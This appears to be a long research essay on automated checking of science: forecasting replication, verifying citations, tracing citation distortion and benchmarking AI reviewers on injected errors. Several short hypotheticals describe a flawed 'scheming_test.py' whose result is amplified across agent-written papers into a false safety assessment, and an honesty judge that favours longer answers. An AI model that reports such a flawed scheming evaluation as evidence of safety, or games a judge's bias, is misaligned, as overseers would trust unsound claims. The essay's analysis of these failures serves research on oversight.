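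SCORE had human forecasts for thousands of claims but few replication outcomes, so the teams designed the systems to predict the experts' forecasts. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the systems matched the distribution of human judgments modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science concluded that earlier successes with machine forecasts warrant some caution.

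A system that imitates experts can be much worse than they are at predicting which claims will replicate. The experts' AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45 between their forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose a system's scores correlate at 0.4 with those forecasts and contain no other information about which claims will replicate. The system's expected correlation with the outcomes is then 0.45 × 0.4, or 0.18, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60. With only a few dozen replications to test it on, nobody could reliably tell such a system from guesswork. A system that imitates experts also inherits their mistakes, such as a misplaced distrust of a particular field.

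### A public competition

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was open to anyone and allowed any automated method, including language models. Teams received the outcomes of several hundred past replications to train on, then estimated the probability that each claim in a new set would replicate. For each new claim, they had the paper's details, a passage stating the result and, where available, its effect size and p-value. One claim was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006). The outcomes in the first round came from SCORE replications that were still unpublished, so no system could have read them.

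| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the outcomes | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour project |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth of claims | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | – | 33% | 29% |

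In the first round, every team did worse than someone who answered 50% for every claim. The teams only beat random numbers between 0 and 1, which score about 0.33 on average. The results were this poor even though each team could enter up to three sets of forecasts and the organisers reported the best one. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, the organisers' preprint, reports a median AUC of 0.53 and a median accuracy of 51%.

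This is far below the roughly 70% achieved by the earlier models. Those models were tested mostly on laboratory experiments in psychology and economics, while SCORE's claims also include links between unemployment and negative framing of the European Union, and between fertility expectations and college enrolment. The earlier researchers also had more opportunity to fit their methods to the test. Altmejd and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same held-out data to choose their algorithm and to report its accuracy, although their preregistered test does not have this problem.

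The systems did much better in the second round. The best entry from each of the 15 teams beat 0.25, and the medians rose to 0.66 for AUC and 63% for accuracy. The systems' forecasts now tended to be higher for claims that replicated than for claims that failed, and bore some relation to the actual replication rates. But the forecasts for the two groups overlapped a lot, centring on a little under 60% for claims that replicated and still on about 50% for claims that failed.

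The organisers had released the first round's outcomes, so the teams could train on 132 claims from the same programme as the new ones. Seven of the teams were also new, and the eight returning teams had time to improve their methods. We can't tell from the competition how much each of these changes contributed to the improvement. If the extra outcomes explain it, the result is encouraging for fields that can afford more than a hundred replications, but less so for fields with none.

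### What a Brier score of 0.20 would mean

Before the third round, the Center for Open Science set a harder target. It said automated prediction would be a viable answer to the shortage of reviewers only if models consistently scored below 0.20, a 20% improvement on the 0.25 that an uninformative forecast would score.

For example, suppose half of a set of claims replicate, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each claim either a high probability p or a low one, 1 − p. The forecaster's Brier score is p × (1 − p), which equals 0.20 when p is about 72%. The higher-rated half of the claims would then replicate 72% of the time and the lower-rated half 28%, a gap of 44 points. In the second round, the teams' gap was 45 points, but only between the top and bottom fifths of claims, which are the easiest to tell apart.

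People do not reliably reach this standard either. The Hong Kong prediction market on classic experiments scored 0.22, though on different claims. A forecaster who met the target exactly would still be wrong about 28% of the claims it rated as likely to replicate. That is good enough for choosing which studies to repeat, but hardly for accepting a result without repeating it. In April 2026, Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science told The New York Times that AI predictions were "still not that impressive."

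### When the field changes

For the third round, the organisers took claims from a different replication project, on health behaviour. Only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25, and some scored considerably worse. The Center for Open Science found that the systems still ranked the claims nearly as well as before, but their probabilities were less accurate, especially the high ones.

Suppose a journal had tested the systems in the second round and decided to trust the top-rated fifth of claims. It would have expected 22% of those claims to fail. In the third round, the ranking was still useful, but 39% of the top-rated fifth failed.

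The organisers suggest that the teams may have expected too many claims to replicate, because the replication rate had been about ten percentage points higher in the earlier rounds. That can explain only part of the decline. If a forecaster's probabilities are ten points too high on average, lowering them all by ten points would improve its Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01. An error of that size would raise a score of 0.245 above 0.25, but would not produce a very poor score.

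Chance may account for some of the rest. Each team's top-rated fifth is only about eight claims, and because every team rated the same 41, combining the teams adds little information. Six of the teams were also new. The round is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy falls when the field changes, though it is the most direct test of the critics' objection so far. In August 2026 the organisers promised a fuller analysis for the autumn, including a comparison with SCORE's own systems, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

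### Software and people in one market

An algorithm that forecasts poorly alone might still improve human judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in markets where researchers traded alongside software.

Each software trader represents one of 402 past studies with a known outcome. Its location depends on 41 features of that study, so similar studies lie close together. When a new claim falls within a certain distance, the trader buys contracts that pay out if the claim has the same outcome as the trader's study. Training kept the traders that made money, added slightly altered copies of them, and removed the rest.

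In 2023, 97 researchers took part alongside software in markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that these mixed markets matched or beat software-only markets in most fields. The average error was slightly lower in the mixed markets, at 0.45 compared with 0.47.

The individual prices are less encouraging. Prices in the software-only market were all between 0.61 and 0.76, so it predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did. The mixed market was right about 16 of the 30. The published prices imply Brier scores of 0.249 for the software-only market and 0.246 for the mixed market. Predicting 57% for every claim, the actual replication rate, would also have scored 0.246. On the 15 claims that also had a market without software, the people alone had a slightly lower average error than the mixed market. These differences mean little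 with so few claims, but they provide no evidence that adding the software helped.

### Language models as forecasters of experiments

The older models were trained on only a few hundred replications. Large language models are also trained on a vast amount of text about how people behave, which might let them predict an experiment's result from its description. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* cites a 2026 *Nature* paper on 70 US survey experiments as evidence that language models can forecast the effects of such experiments at least as well as people can. The Agency Fund is testing this further with a $500,000 contest to forecast the results of randomised trials from their analysis plans. It warns that models trained on published research inherit that research's bias towards positive results.

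In this task, the model estimates what an experiment will find, whereas predicting replication means judging a result that has already been reported. The forecast could help a reviewer, since a published effect much larger than the forecast deserves closer scrutiny. But it would also count against a surprising result that was correct, and it would not flag a flawed experiment with an expected result.

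In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used language models as substitute participants. They had four models answer the questions from 14 psychology studies a thousand times each, then checked whether the original effect appeared in the answers. Nine of the studies had replicated with people and five had not.

The best main result came from Mistral 7B, a small open model that gave usable answers for 11 of the studies. It flagged three of the four that had failed to replicate and wrongly flagged two of the seven that had replicated. Saynova and colleagues summarise this as an F1 score of 77%. Here, F1 combines the share of predicted replications that were correct with the share of actual replications that the model predicted. Predicting that all 11 studies would replicate would have scored 78%, but would have flagged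 none of the failures.

The results also depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. At low temperatures the answers were so uniform that some effects were more than ten times as large as any in the human data. In three cases, an effect was significant in one direction at one temperature and significant in the opposite direction at another. The language models are old, and newer ones may do better, but newer models are also more likely to have been trained on text about these replications, which were published in 2018.

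### A claim unlike any in the training data

The argument for using such forecasts to review alignment research would be that a system that predicts replication well has learned to recognise bad research. Suppose a team trains a model to be more honest, then asks the old and new versions 10,000 questions each. A second AI system judges 48% of the old version's answers and 52% of the new version's to be honest. Nobody has repeated a study like this one.

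A forecaster that relies on past cases has little to go on when a new claim is unlike any of them. If the software traders in the mixed markets respond only to close matches, none of them trades on an unfamiliar claim, and the price is uninformative. If they also respond to distant matches, they all trade on every claim, and the prices come out much the same. Chakravorti and colleagues had to choose a distance between these extremes, which is possible only when some past studies are reasonably similar to the new one.

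The forecaster could fall back on general cues, such as the p-value. In the honesty study the p-value is below 0.0000001, but the same percentages would have given about 0.57 with 100 questions per version. A psychologist would have to recruit thousands of people to get a p-value as small as the study's, while the alignment team only has to leave a program running. Very small p-values could therefore be routine in this kind of research, for both sound and unsound claims.

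Suppose the second AI system tends to judge longer answers as more honest, and the training mainly made the answers longer. Like the claim based on `scheming_test.py`, this claim is then unsound but will replicate, because any team that uses the same judge will see the same difference.

The share of unsound claims that a replication forecast can catch depends on which flaws are common. Suppose that of 100 claims, 60 are sound, 30 have a design flaw that a replication would repeat, and ten rest on too little data. Suppose also that 90% of the sound claims and of those with a design flaw replicate, but only 10% of those with too little data. Eighteen claims then fail to replicate. A forecaster who predicted every outcome correctly would flag those 18, but only 12 of them are unsound, which is 30% of the 40 unsound claims. If instead ten claims had a design flaw and 30 had too little data, the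 same forecaster would catch 28 of the 40, or 70%. The AUC for predicting replication would be 1 in both cases, and in a new field nobody knows which case applies.

A more capable language model might detect the judge's preference for long answers by reasoning about the paper. Scoring the model on whether results replicate would not encourage this. If the model predicted a lower chance of replication because of the flaw, and the result then replicated, its Brier score would be worse.

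## Citations that misreport their sources, and tools that detect them

Citation errors are among the specific flaws that a replication forecast can miss, and they are convenient to check because a reader can compare what a paper says about a source with the source itself. They can also make a paper unsound, because a conclusion that relies on an earlier result nobody obtained lacks support however good the paper's own experiment is.

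Citations can fail in four ways. The cited work may not exist, or it may exist but not show what the author claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives the example of authors who claimed that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. An author may also present a possibility raised in a source as a fact, or cite only the studies that agree with a claim.

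A checker can catch an invented, misreported or overstated source by comparing one sentence with one reference. Selective citation is harder to catch because every sentence may match its source. Catching it requires comparing the reference list with the rest of the literature.

### References that do not exist

Language models can produce convincing references to papers that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were invented in 2025.

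Invented references have appeared in papers accepted by leading AI conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. The share with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. These are lower bounds, since the search concentrated on references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own proceedings. The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. From that scan, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 invented references in 53 accepted papers. Between three and five reviewers had read each paper. In 2026, ACL rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted, after finding that they cited non-existent work.

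When software can't find a cited work in a database, the work often still exists. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers because a reference had no close match in the databases, but people who searched for the missing works confirmed an invented reference in only 295 of those papers. Several flags in one paper were much stronger evidence of invention. Of the 77 papers with four or more flagged references, 59 (77%) had an invented one, compared with about 5% of the papers with a single flag.

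İlter (2026) gives a stronger warning about detection tools in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source, then withdrew the figure in November. The original software had read the references from PDF files, where spaces often go missing, so a paper's identifier could run into the web address printed after it. The lookup then failed, and the software recorded an invented reference. When İlter read the reference lists from the survey papers' source files instead, only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented. The first audit had flagged 939 citations, but none of those 13.

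Nine of the 13 were mixtures of real works. One had the correct arXiv identifier for a real paper, *Self-Refine*, but listed invented authors and a longer title, so looking up the identifier would seem to confirm it. Even the improved software put only five of the 13 among its 49 main suspects, and İlter found the other eight by checking partial matches by hand. Two papers contained 11 of the 13, so a different sample of surveys could give quite a different rate.

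### How often authors misquote real sources

Misquotation is far more common than invented references. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies of medical writing, covering about 32,000 quotations, which include any statement attributed to a source, verbatim or not. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all, occur in 8.0% of quotations, more than fifty times İlter's rate of invented references, although the fields differ. A typical minor error is to refer to 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

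The rate varies so widely between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Some of the variation probably comes from the raters, since they have no shared standard for what counts as an error. However, agreement between raters was good in the seven studies that reported it.

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had estimated in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) that 25.4% of quotations contained errors and 11.9% contained major errors. That estimate was higher because many of the underlying studies reported errors per reference, although a paper often cites the same reference several times. The new analysis corrects for this, and the same correction lowers the figure for the older studies to 17.0%. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in quotation accuracy since the 1980s.

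In an earlier study of psychiatric articles, Baethge rated 21% of the wrong quotations as highly important to the article's message and 74% as moderately important. But a paper that misquotes a source can still reach a sound conclusion if it has other support, so these rates are not an estimate of how many papers are unsound.

### How an automatic checker works

Checking one citation by hand is usually easy, but a paper may have a hundred, so several research groups have built software to check them. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a typical system, which works in four steps.

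The software first finds every sentence that contains a citation and matches each claim in it to its source. In "training on honest answers halves lying [3] but lowers test scores [4]", the claim about lying belongs to source 3 and the claim about test scores to source 4. The software also looks for cautious words such as "suggests", so that it can apply a more lenient standard to claims that use them.

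Next, it checks the reference against scholarly databases and tries to download the full paper. It then looks for passages relevant to the claim. An earlier version divided the paper into overlapping groups of three to five sentences and ranked them by similarity of meaning and shared keywords. The current version gives a language model the whole text.

Finally, the model compares the passages with the claim and chooses one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported, or not enough information. It explains the verdict and links to the passages, so a human reviewer can see what it relied on. The median paper took 11 minutes.

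| Step | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find sentences with citations | 578 such sentences | Found all 578, with 12 false alarms |
| Obtain the full text | 992 references | 57.6% obtained |
| Find the relevant passage | Abstracts | 98% found |
| Find the relevant passage | Full biomedical papers | 68% found |
| Judge the claim from the right passages | Biomedical citations | 72% correct |
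| Complete process | 145 citations in eight manuscripts | 71% correct |

We can infer little about the checker's detection rate from the last figure, because most of the citations in the eight manuscripts were sound and a tool that approved everything would also have scored well. Only one person decided what the correct answers were.

The 72% accuracy depends on a generous scoring rule that counts "partially supported" as "supported". When Mocan and colleagues counted it as "not enough information" instead, accuracy fell to 32%. The 40-point drop implies that for at least 40% of the test citations, the benchmark's label was "supported" but the tool answered "partially supported". If a reviewer treated every "partially supported" verdict as a warning, most of the warnings could be false. People who tried the tool complained that minor differences in terminology were enough to trigger this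 verdict.

RefVerifier's accuracy also depends on the benchmark. With the same generous scoring, it judged 91% of claims correctly on a set with clear contradictions, but only 66% on a set built from deliberately distorted citations.

In *SemanticCite*, Haan (2025) trained small open models to do the same job, and the best of them agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts on 66% of 112 test citations. GPT-4.1's verdicts served as the correct answers, but such automatic labels can be seriously misleading. *AtomCite* (2026), which concerns claims that cite particular pages of long documents, reports that label errors were large enough to reverse the ranking of the checkers it compared.

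Reading the cited papers seems to help when a model doesn't already know the literature. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on astrophysics papers with injected citation errors. A system forced to read the cited papers caught 47% of the errors, and no other system caught more than 27%.

### Where checkers fail

The most basic obstacle for these tools is getting the cited sources. RefVerifier obtained 86% of the references cited by computer science papers but only 35% of those cited by biomedical ones. Suppose 17 of a biomedical paper's 100 citations are wrong, and wrong citations are as likely as others to have a free source. Even a perfect judge would catch only about six of the 17, because it could not read the sources for the other 11. Tools should do better on alignment papers, since much of the literature is free online. A partial copy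 can be worse than none, because RefVerifier sometimes downloaded only the free opening pages of a paywalled article and then gave the verdict "not supported".

Some claims can only be checked against a whole paper. "Earlier work did not control for the length of the answers" may be true even though no passage in the earlier work mentions length. A checker that sends its judge only the three most relevant passages, as Haan's does, cannot confirm such a claim. Haan's system also judges each source separately, so if a claim needs two studies to support it, the system may rate each one only "partially supported" even though together they support it fully.

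Secondary citations can instead make a false claim look supported. If a paper cites a review article for an experimental result, the checker will find the result in the review and approve the citation, even though the review may have misreported the experiment. To verify the result, the checker has to follow the review's own citation to the original study. Secondary citations make up about 5% of quotations in medicine, according to Baethge and Jergas. If 83% of citations were accurate and errors were independent, only 69% of two-step chains would be accurate at both steps.

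### How a weakly supported belief came to look established

When papers cite one another for years, a belief can appear to have far more support than the evidence provides. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one such belief about beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, also produced the protein and were damaged by it.

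Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed for English-language papers on beta amyloid and related molecules in muscle disease. Of the 766 papers found, 242 discussed the belief that these molecules are abnormally present in the muscles of people with the disease. Greenberg collected each statement about this belief and the citations given for it, then classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

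In the resulting network, each paper is a point and each citation is a link to an earlier paper. Of the 675 citations, 636 were supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical. Greenberg then identified the most authoritative papers with an algorithm similar to those that rank web pages. All of the top ten supported the belief, but only four contained data on patients' muscles. These four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four included a count of affected muscle fibres, and their tests could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger molecule it comes from.

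Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of them, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. The laboratory behind the four leading papers had also found two of the molecules in regenerating muscle fibres in other diseases, which suggests that the molecules are not specific to this disease.

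Greenberg defines citation bias as the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to patient data, and the six critical papers received 6%. The leading laboratory never cited one of its own critical papers, although it cited other papers with patient data 104 times when discussing beta amyloid.

Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Suppose a review cites three experiments, and ten later papers cite the review. These 13 citations create 30 chains from a later paper to an experiment, but there are still only three experiments. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while chains of supportive citations increased 777-fold, to 220,553. Critical citations formed 28 chains. Four reviews by the same research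 group lay on 95% of all chains.

Invention covers several ways of creating apparent facts through citation. For example, one paper suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the claim that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations in the network given in support of claims about this order of events, nine were to papers that did not address it. Other authors cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers.

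Authors also misreported results. One study found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited it as confirming the belief, and over the next ten years those citations became part of 7,848 supportive citation chains. A checker that compared each citing sentence with its source could have flagged the three citations at the start.

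To see how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities as well. The simulation does not show that the belief was false, and Greenberg did not test the belief experimentally. A study of one belief also cannot establish how common such distortion is. The neglect may have been innocent, since no review mentioned the critical data and many authors may not have known about them.

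### When every citation is accurate

Seventeen of the papers in the network described experiments on animals or cultured cells altered to produce more of the beta amyloid precursor. These papers had to show that this resembled the human disease. One stated that patients' muscles contain abnormal deposits of beta amyloid, and that there was evidence of unusually high activity of the precursor's gene in patients. For each claim, it cited a paper that had reported the same thing.

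A claim-to-source checker should mark both citations as supported, but the paper omitted the studies that had found little or no beta amyloid in patients and the one that had found no activity of the gene. It also omitted that the researchers it cited for high gene activity later found the gene active in every other muscle disease they examined. A reader would conclude that the experiments modeled this particular disease well, which the full evidence did not justify.

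This omission is hard to prove from a single paper. The 17 papers cited the patient data 32 times, or about twice each. An unbiased author who picked two of the ten data papers at random would still pick two supportive ones 13% of the time (4/10 × 3/9). But across the 17 papers, 31 of the 32 citations went to the four supportive papers, which is very hard to explain by chance.

### What a tool would need to notice

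To detect selective citing, a tool would have to find the other papers that tested the same claim, including uncited ones. It would then have to separate papers with original data from papers that only repeat the claim, and work out what each result implies. Greenberg could identify authorities and amplification by computation alone, but had to read the papers carefully to find which ones contained relevant data and which citations had invented facts. Language models might now do much of that reading.

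The tool would also need to judge whether an omission was reasonable. Every paper leaves out most of the literature, and an author may ignore a contrary study because it was badly done. A tool that required equal numbers of citations for each side would give weak studies too much influence and raise many false alarms.

RefVerifier and SemanticCite do not look for evidence an author left out, since they compare claims only with the sources the author chose. Haan describes other platforms that classify whether a citing statement supports or contradicts the paper it cites. These could reveal an open dispute, but 94% of the citations in Greenberg's network were supportive, so a count of supporting and contradicting statements would have reproduced the distortion. *Micropublications*, a 2014 proposal, would help more. It describes a format that lets software link each claim to the data and methods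 behind it, and anyone could use it to build a network like Greenberg's. The format alone would not show which missing evidence an author should have mentioned.

A language model that can search the literature could attempt the whole task, but its accuracy at comparing a sentence with a source would not measure how well it notices omissions. Researchers could test this by taking reviews that discuss both sides of a question, deleting the contrary evidence from some of them, and measuring how often the model objects to the altered reviews (its detection rate) and to the unaltered ones (its false-alarm rate).

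Amplification could happen much faster in automated alignment research than it did in medicine. Suppose an agent reports the result of `scheming_test.py`, a second agent includes it in a summary, and twenty later papers accurately cite the summary as evidence that the model does not scheme. A safety assessment that relied on those papers would appear to have twenty sources but would rest on one experiment. A tool that traced every citation back to its data would expose the repetition, but not a flaw in the test. It might also find contrary evidence more easily than Greenberg could, if the agents logged every experiment and the tool could search the ones they never wrote up.

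## How many errors AI reviewers find in research papers

A reader can check a citation against its source, but has to find a wrong number or an invalid proof step within the paper itself. Researchers have two ways to measure how often AI reviewers find such errors. They can collect papers with known errors or insert errors into good papers, then see which errors the reviewer reports.

Known errors in real papers make realistic tests for AI reviewers, and peer reviewers often missed them. But a collection of known errors leaves out those that nobody has found or that the authors never admitted, which may be quite different, and the retraction notice may be in a language model's training data. It is also hard to tell whether a reviewer's other flags are false, because nobody knows what else is wrong with the papers.

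When researchers inject errors into a paper, they know what is wrong and where. They can choose the type and severity of each error, and compare reviews of the altered paper with reviews of the original. But they can't be sure that the injected errors resemble the ones authors make, or occur in similar proportions.

### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The researchers started from papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv and from complaints on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could find it without consulting any other document.

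Ten models received the text and images of each paper and listed possible errors. OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of the known errors, and no other model found more than about 10%. Only 6.1% of o3's flags matched a known error. Son and colleagues counted the rest as false, although some may have been real errors that nobody had reported.

Detection rates differ greatly by type of error. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. Those two types make up 64 of the 91 errors, and only two errors concern the setup of an experiment. Badly designed experiments may be underrepresented, because an author can argue for years that a missing control doesn't matter but can hardly deny that the same image appears twice.

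Newer systems do much better on the mathematical errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on the 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the harder ones, found 26 (89.7%).

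Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with the original 21.1%, but the comparison exaggerates the progress. The older figure covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images. The new test also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, and the newer model may have seen some of the withdrawal notices. Jayaram and colleagues report detection rates but not the number of false flags.

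Authors' opinions give some idea of how often the tool's flags are wrong. Google offered an earlier version of the tool to authors before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and it reviewed over 4,700 papers. Of the 857 authors who answered a survey, over 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% of STOC respondents and 65% of ICML respondents considered it mostly or entirely factual. About one in three ICML respondents and one in nine STOC respondents said the tool had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer.

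### Conclusions that no longer follow

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether AI reviewers notice when a paper's conclusions do not follow from its results. They treat a paper as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a main finding. A paper is sound only if each level supports the next.

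A language model extracted this structure from nearly 150 AI papers and then broke one link at a time. In one paper, it changed a claim that a system beat text-only systems and earlier speech models into a claim that the system beat all existing models. In another, it added a 7% improvement to the conclusion that no experiment had shown. In a third, it lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, which weakened the support for the conclusion drawn from that score. For comparison, the model also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling.

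A reviewer that notices faulty reasoning should, on average, write more critical reviews and focus more on soundness. Dycke and Gurevych measured this by the number of comments on the paper's logic, the share of positive statements and the overall score. The faulty reasoning had no significant effect on the reviews.

This test measures an average shift, so it could miss a reviewer that mentioned the flaw but changed little else. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) scored reviews of 115 of the altered papers more directly, counting an error as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. The paper's own system found 27% of the errors, and the next best found 21%. Three other systems, fine-tuned on conference reviews, found 2%, 5% and 17%.

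ProReviewer logs the claims it still has to verify and the questions it has yet to answer. Some of the injected errors appeared in this log but were left out of the final review, so ProReviewer's detection rate partly reflects poor judgment about what matters. It also missed numerical inconsistencies and claims that reversed cause and effect.

These systems ran on fairly small or open models, and stronger models may do better. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, injected errors into papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. A program called OpenAIReview found 71.6% of them when running on GPT-5.5, the best result of any combination tested, but only 33.0% when running on a cheaper Gemini model.

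OpenAIReview reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the definitions, assumptions and claims so far. This helped most with faulty reasoning, where detection rose from 36.8% with a single prompt to 68.4%. Detection of changed mathematical symbols improved less, probably because a reviewer can often spot a wrong symbol within one passage, while an unsupported conclusion may come many pages after the results. The 27% and the 68.4% come from different systems tested on different injected errors, so we can't tell how much of the gap is progress.

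### 357 errors in thirty preprints

Zubeldia and colleagues, whose citation results appear above, tested twelve reviewers on a wider range of errors. They used 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, all too recent to be in the models' training data.

A language model injected 357 errors of four types: citations, numbers, mathematics and "general issues", which range from typos to contradictions between sections. Each type had three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal of a figure in the abstract. A clear one might turn −1.5 into −5.1, and a blatant one might give percentages that add up to 115%. Each paper had three altered copies with one error of each type, and a clean copy for measuring false positives. (One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors.)

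The reviewers included three leading models. Each received two separate prompts, one a single-sentence request for a referee report and the other almost 6,000 words of instructions. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, also received both prompts. Skepthical, the team's own system, uses models from three companies and has separate modules for citations, numbers and mathematics. The other three were publicly available reviewers.

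| Reviewer | Astrophysics errors found | Machine-learning errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
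| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The 95% intervals extend about five to nine percentage points either side of most of these figures, so small differences mean little. But the choice of model matters a lot. With the same one-sentence prompt, the share of errors GPT-5.5 found was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in both fields.

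The prompt also matters, especially for the weaker models. The long instructions raised Gemini's rate by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, and GPT-5.5's by 1 and 17. Most of the gain came from telling the models what to look for. A 471-word prompt that named the main kinds of error, with brief examples, raised Claude Opus 4.7's rate from 37% to 53% in astrophysics, as much as the long instructions did. Such a prompt helps only with errors that somebody has thought to list, and a list of common errors would be unlikely to mention a file name like `scheming_test.py`.

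The two lowest-scoring reviewers are small models specialised in reviewing. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, and the other is a detector from PaperAudit-Bench, a benchmark for finding errors in research papers. Both missed more than 95% of even the blatant errors and did hardly better on papers in machine learning, their own field. Learning to imitate past reviews seems to have taught OpenReviewer-8B little about checking a paper, though its small size may also explain the result.

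Skepthical had no clear lead over GPT-5.5 in astrophysics when GPT-5.5 used the 471-word prompt. GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in a single call, which is statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's 70.6%, but it raised more false flags.

### Which errors stay hidden

The next table shows the average detection rate by severity, leaving out the two small models.

| Error type | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
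|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General issues | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The reviewers found more blatant errors than subtle ones in every row. Citation errors were the hardest to find. In astrophysics, they missed three-quarters of even the blatant ones, such as a citation that reversed the source's conclusion.

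The pattern is different for general issues, where the reviewers found a smaller share of the clear errors than of the subtle ones. The subtle errors are typos, broken references and small changes of notation. The clear ones include methods that contradict the results and evidence that doesn't exist. In one astrophysics paper, for example, the injected text justified a choice of data by citing problems seen "in our preliminary checks", but those checks appear nowhere else in the paper. In machine learning, the reviewers found 71% of the subtle errors, which are cosmetic, but only 45% of the clear ones, which could change what a reader should believe. The overall detection rates count both kinds equally.

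Lee and colleagues' integrity check showed that references to work that never happened are a particular concern in AI-written research. An invented check is hard to find because it contradicts nothing, so a reviewer has to notice that the evidence is missing.

Omissions are even harder to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) injected 100 errors into ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. GPT-5.5 found 71, the most of any system, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions.

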